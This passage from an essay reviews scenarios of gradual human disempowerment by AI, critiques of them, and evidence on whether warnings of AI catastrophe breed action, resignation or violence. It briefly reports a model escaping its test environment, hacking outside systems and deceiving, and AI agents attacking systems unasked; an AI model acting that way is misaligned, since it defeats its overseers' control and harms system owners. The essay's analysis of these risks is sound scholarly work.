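Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis has a more violent ending, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require such a shock, and people might lose their influence while electricity and goods remained available.

Her scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes needed for a basic income, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Forged videos have made it hard to agree on facts. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs, each with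 its own technology and finance.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it hard for governments to restore order or cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier world might have survived the attack, so the earlier decisions that made this one fragile deserve much of the blame for the collapse.

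The weak point is the claim that nobody could recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic shows how quickly a local crisis can become global, but most economies and governments recovered from it, so it gives little support to the idea that a global crisis would be permanent.

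### The missing resistance

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that gradual scenarios leave out too much of society. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he credits them with bringing in politics, economics and culture, but says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group consider only reactions that push a change further in the same direction (positive feedback) and leave out those that slow or reverse it (negative feedback). He concludes that their scenarios are still technologically deterministic, because people slide towards catastrophe without meaningfully opposing it.

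The word "only" is too strong, because Kasirzadeh says that citizens resist surveillance, that her scenario allows for local recoveries, and that negative feedback can contain a crisis up to some threshold. But Jedlička is right about where her scenario leads. In it, resistance to surveillance makes governments watch people more closely, and the riots after the blackouts add to the chaos. As he reads *Gradual Disempowerment*, an AI-enhanced security apparatus keeps any revolution in check.

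He proposes several mechanisms that could lead to different outcomes. One is that people act on their interpretation of what AI is doing to them, which may be wrong. If a company blames AI for redundancies caused by a bad business decision, the public may still turn against AI.

Interpretations matter more once people organise around them. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, opposed by a movement of people who have lost work or independence to it. Each side's campaign would give the other a reason to recruit. He sees early signs of this opposition in hunger strikes outside AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023.

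Lock-in makes early choices hard to undo. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and the result constrained later builders. Jedlička expects decisions about whether to publish AI models openly, or which rules to train into them, to have similarly lasting effects.

Countries may also take different paths. The European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control both the technology and public discussion of it. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit's group fears. The group answers that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't. This resembles Dafoe's argument about selection, and it works only if the countries that replace people become strong enough to overwhelm the rest.

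The last mechanisms are psychological. Jedlička describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children grew attached to a warm, touchable robot within days and turned to it for comfort when their mothers were away, even though it couldn't speak. People attached to more capable machines might defend them politically. Others might feel that the machines were limiting their freedom and push back, a response psychologists call reactance.

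Several of these mechanisms could speed up disempowerment. Attachment could make people welcome it, and lock-in could make it permanent. The mechanisms could lead to more outcomes than the gradual scenarios suggest, but that doesn't mean most outcomes are safer.

### Acting before the machines arrive

Jedlička calls a sudden change of course a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold in AI development, often imagined as the point when AI starts to improve itself faster than people can follow. A social singularity is a break in social life caused by people's expectation that this threshold is near. It could come first, and it could prevent AI from ever reaching the threshold.

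For example, millions of people might become convinced that superintelligence was two years away and elect a government that closed the largest data centres. Their belief in the prediction would have helped make it false. Jedlička also allows for less hopeful versions, in which governments crush the unrest and entrench the existing order, or people ignore the warnings and the technology arrives anyway.

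He says the term means more than protest or delays to regulation, and applies only once the reaction is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. But he doesn't say how much redirection is enough, and without a threshold it would be hard to tell a social singularity from an unusually successful political campaign until long afterwards. He acknowledges that his framework isn't a complete predictive model and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest broke out.

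### One wave of job losses

Job losses are a good test because both sides expect them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the pessimistic scenario as a flowchart in which AI becomes more capable, companies adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford to meet their basic needs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* explains why these people might be unable to stop the process. Suppose a country's insurers replace most of their claims staff with AI. The staff can't threaten to strike, because the insurers no longer need them. As tax revenue from wages falls and revenue from AI companies rises, the finance ministry has more reason to listen to those companies. The former staff can still campaign, but they have to reach the public through feeds that AI systems fill and sort.

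Jedlička would expect the same redundancies to provoke resistance. He notes that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the displaced workers of the past. They could find allies among people who object to AI for other reasons, such as surveillance. The screenwriters' strike supports his view, since it won rules on how studios could use AI, but it was effective because the studios still needed the writers.

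A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much depends on the strength and timing of the opposition. Suppose competition would eliminate 6 per cent of a country's original jobs every year if nobody resisted. Opponents save or restore some jobs through strikes, taxes and laws. They need both people with a grievance and people with leverage, so suppose the share of jobs they save or restore each year is proportional to the share already lost multiplied by the share still held. The multiplier is 0.32 for strong opposition and 0.20 for weak opposition.

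| Share of original jobs people still hold | Saved each year by strong opposition | Saved each year by weak opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 75% | 6.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 50% | 8.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 25% | 6.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 10% | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |

Strong opposition that starts early stops the losses when people still hold 75 per cent of the jobs, because it then prevents the full loss of six percentage points a year. Weak opposition only slows the losses, to one point a year when half the jobs are gone, and they then speed up again as people lose leverage.

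Even strong opposition can fail if it takes too long to organise. If people take ten years, they still hold 40 per cent of the jobs, and their opposition saves 7.7 percentage points a year, enough to bring jobs back. If they take thirteen years, they hold 22 per cent, their opposition saves only 5.5 points a year, and the losses continue until no jobs are left. People resist in all of these cases, so showing that they would resist isn't enough to refute *Gradual Disempowerment*.

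The calculation applies better to strikes than to elections, since an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone's. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that voting also loses its power, either because governments stop acting on the results or because AI-made culture changes what people vote for.

### What each account needs

The gradual scenarios are right only if AI replaces people in most of the roles that give them leverage, including soldiers, police and officials. People would have to lose that leverage before they could organise to use it, and countries that held out would have to fail. The loss would also have to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them, and institutions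 that can change the arrangement. A full argument has to explain how all three would stop working.

Jedlička's account depends on people noticing the harm, blaming AI or its owners, and organising while companies and governments still depend on them. Their opposition must then change how AI is developed or used, rather than just provoke a crackdown. His historical examples are good evidence that people resist disruptive machines, but not that their resistance succeeds. The Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

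A commenter in *Also very rough response* made a similar historical objection to Kulveit's comparison with the monarchy, arguing that kings didn't lose their power smoothly and unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later British kings gave way after seeing what had happened to Louis XVI. This history counts against the idea that power is lost unnoticed, but the kings stand for humanity in the comparison, and they lost their power even though they resisted.

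### The authors' possible reply

Kulveit's group can answer that they are trying to explain what Jedlička treats as an omission. They say people will find it hard to resist because the process that harms them also removes their means of resistance. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one such process. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible. The paper concludes that challenging the decisions eventually becomes impossible, a much stronger claim than saying it becomes difficult.

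*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people judge cultural change by values their culture gave them, so if AI changed those values, they might never feel that they had lost anything. Consumer boycotts and elections would then fail, because nobody would want to use them. This is a serious possibility but hard to test, since people would seem equally content whether they had been well served or had had their values changed. The paper also accepts that people can in principle recognise economic and political disempowerment. The conflict Jedlička expects therefore remains possible, because people who lose their jobs will notice even if their values have changed.

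The proposed remedies also require collective agency. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring how much influence people have kept, limiting or taxing AI's role in important systems, and strengthening democratic institutions. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that would watch different sectors for accumulating harms and share what they found, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. But there is little in the scenarios themselves about the unions, parties or movements that might demand these measures.

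It is also unclear whether the remedies would be enough. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper but said that he knew of no good solution and that all the known options seemed horrible. He thought the prospects were worst for anyone who rejects, on principle, every way of steering the future collectively.

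## Whether warnings of catastrophe lead to action or resignation

Jedlička's example of frightened voters who close the data centres shows how a prediction can fail because people believe it. Critics of apocalyptic framing worry that people who expect a disaster will instead stop trying to prevent it.

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His main example was a sound bank that failed because depositors believed a rumour that it was insolvent and rushed to withdraw their money. He also described the self-defeating prophecy, which proves false because people react to it. In an earlier paper he had suggested that Karl Marx's prediction of growing misery encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the predicted trend.

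### A forecast that changes the risk

The effect of a warning can depend heavily on its audience, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a trusted agency announces that the risk of some disaster is *a*, and everyone believes it. In a society where alarm prompts action, the true risk becomes 0.6 − 0.5*a*, while in one where alarm leads to resignation, the true risk becomes 0.2 + 0.5*a*.

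| Announced risk | True risk if alarm prompts action | True risk if alarm breeds resignation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 100% | 10% | 70% |

A forecast of 40 per cent comes true in both societies, so you can't tell from its accuracy how people responded. If the agency instead announces 60 per cent, the risk falls to 30 per cent in the first society and rises to 50 per cent in the second. The agency has overstated the risk in both cases. Critics in the first society could accuse the agency of doubling the true figure, although an accurate forecast of 40 per cent would have left everyone in more danger.

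If half of a population responds to a warning with action and half with resignation, and the effects average out, the true risk is 40 per cent whatever risk the agency announces. A study that finds no average effect from a warning may therefore have missed two large effects that cancel out.

### The case for frightening people

The philosopher Hans Jonas defended dire warnings in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He proposed a "heuristics of fear", or using fear to find out what matters. He thought people recognise an evil more easily than a good, and often learn what they value only when they imagine losing it. Fear for the people modern technology might harm doesn't come naturally, since most of them are distant or not yet born, and Jonas thought we have a duty to cultivate it.

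He also argued that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, so when forecasts of a technology's effects conflict, the bad forecast should count for more than the good one. He thought it would be unjust to mock alarmists if the disaster never came, since they might have helped to prevent it.

Jonas's rule is hard to apply when every option comes with a catastrophic forecast. Banning a line of biological research may prevent an engineered plague or the discovery of a vaccine against one. The rule also does not address how frightened people behave.

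Günther Anders thought that the "Promethean gap" kept people in the nuclear age from being frightened enough. He urged them to have the courage to be afraid and to frighten their neighbours. In his retelling of the biblical flood, Noah has warned everyone for years without effect, so he puts on mourning clothes and sits in the street. Passers-by ask who has died. Noah answers that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that the story will turn out false.

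*Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018) compared the work of Anders, Martin Heidegger and Hannah Arendt with modern existential-risk research. Hecker argued that researchers in the field believed they were almost alone in their concerns partly because they had neglected this older work. In Hecker's view, they treat the future as a technological optimisation problem. By contrast, Noah's performance was meant to make his neighbours feel a loss they already knew about in the abstract.

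The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built on Jonas and Anders in a 2002 book on what he called enlightened doomsaying. He thought people often know a catastrophe is coming without believing it, because they see it as one of many possible futures and assume a different one will happen. Dupuy recommended that they instead regard the catastrophe as a fixed part of their future and work to avoid it.

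This sounds contradictory. If the catastrophe is certain, prevention is pointless, and if people prevent it, it was never part of their future and they had no reason to fear it. Dupuy's answer was to look for a description of the future that would still be true after people reacted to it. In the example above, that is the forecast of 40 per cent. If people reacted ten times as strongly, so that the true risk was 0.6 − 5*a*, the forecast would be 10 per cent. It could not be zero however strongly they reacted, because a forecast of zero would prompt no action and leave the risk at 60 per cent.

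Dupuy therefore kept a small chance of catastrophe in his picture of the future. He compared it to nuclear deterrence, in which leaders stay careful because an accident could always start the war they are trying to avoid. The logic works, but it removes much of the certainty that made the doctrine striking. The qualification is also hard to fit in a headline, and a reader who hears only that the catastrophe is certain is left with an unconditional prophecy.

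### The drumbeat of doom

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case against warnings of catastrophe in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He complained that few writers on technological risk had considered the cumulative effect of a "drumbeat of doom". He asked why anyone would give up fossil fuels or rethink nuclear policy if humanity is finished anyway. He cited a survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. He also cited the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who blamed "collapse anxiety" for the fact that Americans did not become happier as they became richer.

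Émile Torres, the co-author of *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, replied that writers on existential risk had thought about this effect. Bostrom, for instance, had written in his founding paper that the point was to look soberly at what could go wrong, not to wallow in gloom. Others in the field had discussed "existential hope", the idea that the future could be extremely good. Torres found no data behind Easterbrook's claim and suggested that fear, which had led Torres to study the subject, might equally lead people to fly less, give to charity or vote for politicians who think beyond the next election.

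That last piece of evidence is weak, because people made passive by fear rarely write books about existential risk. Torres also accepted that the effect Pinker described was possible, and had written about what the environmental scholar Jennifer Jacquet calls the "anthropocebo effect", a pessimism that makes people accept destruction as inevitable. Torres and Pinker disagree mainly about how common the effect is and whether other writers have ignored it.

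Pinker added that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. Torres replied that emotions matter most when the risks are real. Emotions affect whether people act on a forecast, even though they have no bearing on whether it is true.

### The survey that Pinker cited

To show that warnings cause resignation, a study would have to find that people who hear them do less because they no longer think acting would help. Evidence of worry is not enough, because a woman may be very worried about AI (concern), doubt that she or anyone else can affect it (a low sense of efficacy), still tell a pollster that she favours strict laws (policy support), and never sign a petition or go to a meeting (action). Most studies measure only one or two of these four things.

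The survey behind Pinker's claim, reported in Randle and Eckersley's *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015), measured concern and general attitudes. It covered 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, through an online panel in early 2013. Of these, 54 per cent saw at least an even chance that our way of life would end within a hundred years, and 24 per cent saw at least an even chance that humans would be wiped out. Respondents also rated six statements about the future. Randle and Eckersley classed the first two in the table as nihilism and the last two as activism.

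| Share who agreed | End of way of life: under 50% chance | End of way of life: 50% or more | Extinction: under 50% chance | Extinction: 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must focus on ourselves and those we love | 42% | 52% | 44% | 60% |
| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future | 35% | 33% | 32% | 38% |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 77% | 79% | 78% | 77% |
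| Hope rests with a growing movement for a fairer, more sustainable world | 70% | 66% | 69% | 65% |

Pinker correctly reported that 52 per cent of the pessimists agreed with the statement about protecting their families. But 42 per cent of the more optimistic group agreed with it too, and 79 per cent of the pessimists said that people needed to transform their way of life. Respondents didn't have to choose between the statements, so at least 31 per cent of the pessimists must have agreed with both.

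The second statement is closer to the attitude Pinker described as "Eat, drink, and be merry". People who expected the end of our way of life were slightly less likely than others to agree with the statement, though those who expected extinction were more likely to.

The two groups differed most on another statement, that the world faces a final conflict between good and evil. Among people who saw at least an even chance of extinction, 58 per cent agreed, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. Many in the first group may have expected the end for religious reasons unrelated to scientists' warnings. The survey can't show how warnings affect people, because nobody in it was randomly chosen to receive one.

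More recent work shows why it matters what people think will cause the end. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a measure that the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues developed. It covers how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans or divine forces will cause it, how much personal control they think they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad. Two people who expect the world to end soon can therefore disagree about whether anyone can stop it. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime fear global risks more than others do and "want to take costly action to stop them". This is evidence against a general link between apocalyptic belief and resignation, though it is also only a correlation.

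### What fear does to behaviour

Health researchers have run many experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat and usually recommend a way to avoid it. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* describes one of the main theories, the extended parallel process model. According to this model, frightened people will try to control either the danger or their fear. A smoker who is frightened of cancer will try to quit if she thinks she can. If she doubts that she can, she may avoid the subject or decide that the doctors are exaggerating. The second reaction is close to what Pinker had in mind.

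In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, a fear appeal moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so a random person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a random person who didn't about 58 per cent of the time. Fear appeals worked better when they told people they could do what the message recommended, but they had some effect even without this. Pacific Standard's *Boo! Now, Do What I Say* quotes Albarracín's conclusion that there are "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

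This is the best evidence against the claim that fear generally makes people passive. But most of the messages concerned dangers that people could reduce on their own, such as smoking, unprotected sex or missing a vaccination. Nobody can protect themselves from a superintelligent system by changing their habits. They would have to rely on collective agency, and people who are sure they can change their own behavior may still doubt that there will ever be a treaty.

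There is also less evidence about behaviour than about intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the fear appeal made no difference.

Climate change is a closer comparison, because individuals can do little about it alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a range of messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information that aroused negative emotions increased sharing of a post about climate change the most, by 12.1 per cent. To measure effort, the researchers gave participants a tedious number-checking task and had real trees planted for those who completed it. None of the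 messages or exercises increased tree planting, and the gloomy information reduced it. The gloomy information also lowered support for climate policy among people who were already sceptical.

Pinker could cite the fall in tree planting, since people who had read bad news were less willing to work, though more willing to click. But it isn't clear that they had lost hope. Several other interventions also reduced tree planting, perhaps because participants had already done a writing or reading exercise and had less patience for another task. The sceptics probably didn't give up either, since people who doubt that a danger exists can oppose a policy against it without feeling helpless.

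Good news can also weaken people's motivation. In a 2016 experiment, the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions lowered Americans' distress and sense of risk, which reduced their motivation to help. Telling people about their own part in the problem doesn't necessarily help either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a 2025 comparison of many strategies, found that showing people their carbon footprints didn't change their behaviour.

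### Concern about AI and support for rules

Critics of warnings about AI often argue instead that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that described such talk as "fearmongering" and called for discussion of "actual risks".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms such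 as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe.

In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was the worst result for the headlines. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. It didn't recur in the third and largest experiment, where the rating was slightly higher.

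These experiments provide good evidence about distraction but almost none about resignation. Someone could worry about both extinction and bias yet think that nobody can do anything about either. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about petitions and policies in some of the experiments, but their article reports only how people assessed AI's risks and benefits.

A smaller study came closer to measuring whether people want action. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard lecture and compared 89 people's answers from before and after. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and they agreed more strongly that the risk should be a global priority. If the lecture had left them resigned, they might have given the risk a lower priority even as their estimates rose. But the study had no control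 group, and people who go to a lecture on existential risk are unusually interested in it, as their first estimate shows.

Polls find a similar combination of worry and support for rules among the wider public. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, 56 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, and 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its poll made voters choose between two approaches on each question. Even so, the level of support for an off switch suggests that most voters think something can be done. The poll can't show whether warnings produced that support.

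Focus groups give some idea of how worry about AI relates to support for rules. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes two rounds it held in July and August. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions to arguments for AI safety rules. In the first round, they supported six specific measures, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly persuasive to liberals but not to conservatives.

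In the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked outside systems and behaved deceptively. Participants found a future catastrophe much more plausible after this, and many were horrified. They still wanted rules, though some liberals doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them. Some conservative men worried that American rules wouldn't restrain China, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

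Those doubts about efficacy concerned particular institutions, not whether anything could be done. A few focus groups can't show how common such doubts are. They also can't show that the story of the incident caused the change between rounds, because Engagious rewrote other parts of the script too.

### From support to action

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured both policy support and willingness to act. In late 2024 they ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three versions of a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while a control group read nothing. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, he or she predicted growth and promised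 to promote the technology. The balanced version combined the two.

The pessimistic statement raised the share of participants who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 64 per cent. The optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Participants could then choose from three real petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign one, while the optimistic statement reduced it by 3 points and the balanced statement by 3.5.

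The reassuring statement, rather than the pessimistic one, put people off signing, a result similar to that of Hornsey and Fielding's experiment. This suggests that the bleak prediction did not breed resignation. However, the pessimistic statement was about jobs rather than extinction, and it ended with a promise of help, so its readers heard about a remedy along with the danger. Battiston and colleagues also found no lasting effect on policy preferences when they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

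The experiment also suggests that stated intentions may be a poor guide to action. About 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 per cent of the sample signed one. Most people who support a cause do nothing about it, whether or not anyone has frightened them, so a low level of activism isn't evidence of fatalism.

Campaigners have looked for messages that would get more people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about existential risk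 scored lowest overall.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against each other. Suppose messages about jobs made people 10 points more willing to contact a politician, and messages about extinction made them 5 points more willing. The extinction messages would still rank last, even though they had worked. Without a control group that saw no message, the test can't show whether talk of extinction made anyone less willing to act. Participants also judged which messages were compelling, and the researchers didn't observe what they did afterwards.

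Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also discuss an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on an American city and helped mobilise the public. They attribute the film's effect to viewers' knowledge of Hiroshima and to many viewers' memories of cities bombed in the Second World War. The focus groups' response to the OpenAI incident fits this explanation, since the incident gave people something real to picture.

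Everyone who wrote the paper works for an organisation that campaigns or advises on such issues, and they want to mobilise people over jobs and children partly to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Their advice could be sound even if warnings of extinction don't discourage anyone, because a campaign with limited money should use its most persuasive message, and a message can be unpersuasive without making people feel helpless.

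Their earlier research comes closer to addressing efficacy. In surveys and interviews in five countries, respondents tended to see AI as something that happens to them, which added to their sense of grievance. Warnings might have contributed to that feeling, but so might companies' release of AI products without asking the public.

### Does it help to say that people have a choice?

Researchers could test the critics' claim directly by describing the same danger to different groups of people but varying the account of who controls it. One group might read that "superintelligence will arrive within five years and could kill everyone". Another would read that "four companies are trying to build superintelligence within five years, and governments could stop them". Two more groups would read similar articles about a mild danger. The researchers would then ask participants whether they, or people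 acting together, could change the outcome, and offer them a real petition to sign. If a sense of inevitability leads to resignation, the first group should be less likely to sign than the second, even though both are equally frightened.

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on AI. The nearest recent work, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), reports experiments in which predictions of individual participants' choices influenced what they chose. The effect persisted even when participants repeatedly saw that the predictions had been wrong, and a human expert's predictions had a stronger effect than an AI system's.

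This shows that a confident forecast can shape people's behaviour without frightening them. It partly supports the idea that experts who call superintelligence inevitable make people act as though it were. But participants had complete control over their own choices, whereas a citizen who hears a forecast about superintelligence has to guess how companies, governments and millions of other people will respond.

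### When the action is violent

Some critics worry instead that apocalyptic warnings will make people act too drastically. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and may think ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares this with the Islamic State, which used an apocalyptic vision to justify its brutality, and with white supremacists who try to hasten the collapse of society.

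Her main example is an attack in April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. According to Abrams, he wrote a manifesto that described humanity's coming destruction and listed AI company leaders to kill. In this case, the link between the belief and the choice of target is fairly clear.

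Her second example is weaker. The Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, grew out of an online community where concern about AI is common, and their leader came to support violence to stop AI. But none of the dead, who included a landlord and a border agent, was building AI. Abrams also mentions Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombing campaign began in 1978. His manifesto attacked industrial society mainly for destroying human freedom and dignity, which suggests that people can turn to violence against technologists without forecasting extinction.

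A few cases can't show how much the warnings contributed to the attacks, because nobody knows what the attackers would have done without the warnings. Hardly anyone who shares the fear becomes violent. An essay in New Humanist in late 2025 cited a poll in which 39 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, which would be roughly 100 million adults. The essay described AI safety activism as "almost monastic", with few protests and most of the work done at computers.

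But a very small effect could still be dangerous. If warnings turned one in ten million of those adults into an attacker, there would be ten attackers. No survey or experiment of the usual size could detect such a change, so the lack of statistical evidence for Abrams's claim is only weak evidence against it.

Abrams recommends that industry leaders stay open about the risks but rely on facts rather than fear. That might help a little, though a calm and accurate account of what some researchers believe would still include a substantial chance of extinction. The *New Humanist* essay suggests another danger, that people will turn to violence when peaceful routes to change seem closed. If so, a warning that names a law or treaty people can campaign for may be safer than an equally frightening one that offers no remedy.

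The essay also warns that frightened governments could pass hasty laws or claim emergency powers that outlast the panic. This form of response risk comes from overreaction rather than resignation.

The same audience can respond to warnings of catastrophe in opposite ways, with violence or with resignation. Both responses may involve a loss of faith in collective agency. Someone who no longer believes that laws or treaties will work may do nothing, or may decide that everything depends on one person's act. An attack on a chief executive is wrong, and it also makes little strategic sense if competition is driving the danger, because the company can appoint a successor and its rivals will carry on.

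## Who is responsible when no single actor could prevent the harm

If a company's rivals would carry on without it, it can seem that nobody in particular is to blame for the harm their race causes. The dispute of autumn 2026 centered on that idea. People at the leading AI companies said their work might kill everyone, and most of them continued.

### What the insiders said

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in seven posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be careful. In his view, a private company should not launch such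 a gamble.

Forlini's complaint that Coxon did not say what anyone should do is too harsh. Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American companies, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked other researchers whether they would put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. But he suggested almost nothing that the general public could do.

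Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent in a reply saying Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he rated the risk from existing models as low. His estimate was therefore mostly about systems that nobody had yet decided to release.

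A few days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models, though he ruled out a halt. He pointed to AI's increasing role in building its own successors and to a recent attack by a swarm of AI agents on computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whatever its rivals did, but said that limits on the speed of progress would need agreement, first among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments.

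Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post, paddo (2026) pointed out that the two agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wanted Anthropic to keep building.

### Decisions presented as fate

O'Sullivan made the fullest version of the critics' charge before the dispute began, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema. He describes a "manufacture of inevitability", in which investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers go where the money is, and governments avoid regulating companies they regard as national champions. The prediction then comes true because it attracted the resources to make it true. He thinks executives who say that nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us".

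Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, makes a similar complaint about everyday AI. She argues that technological determinism makes change look inevitable when it is a choice, and urges people to use their power as consumers and citizens. Her article covers chatbots, workplaces and data centres but not extinction, so it supports the charge against determinism but not the one against people who warn of catastrophe.

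Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, applied the charge to the September warnings. She doesn't claim to know what the executives believe, but argues that talk of extinction is convenient for them either way, because it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Ball also blames the public debate for its assumption that the people who make a technology must know best what it will do.

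Mudd explains the neglect of people's choices differently. The people accelerating AI vividly imagine its rewards, such as cured diseases, abundance and even escape from biology, while the public hears of the danger in abstract terms, such as model behaviour and alignment failures. On her account, societies could fail to restrain AI even if no company were trying to mislead them.

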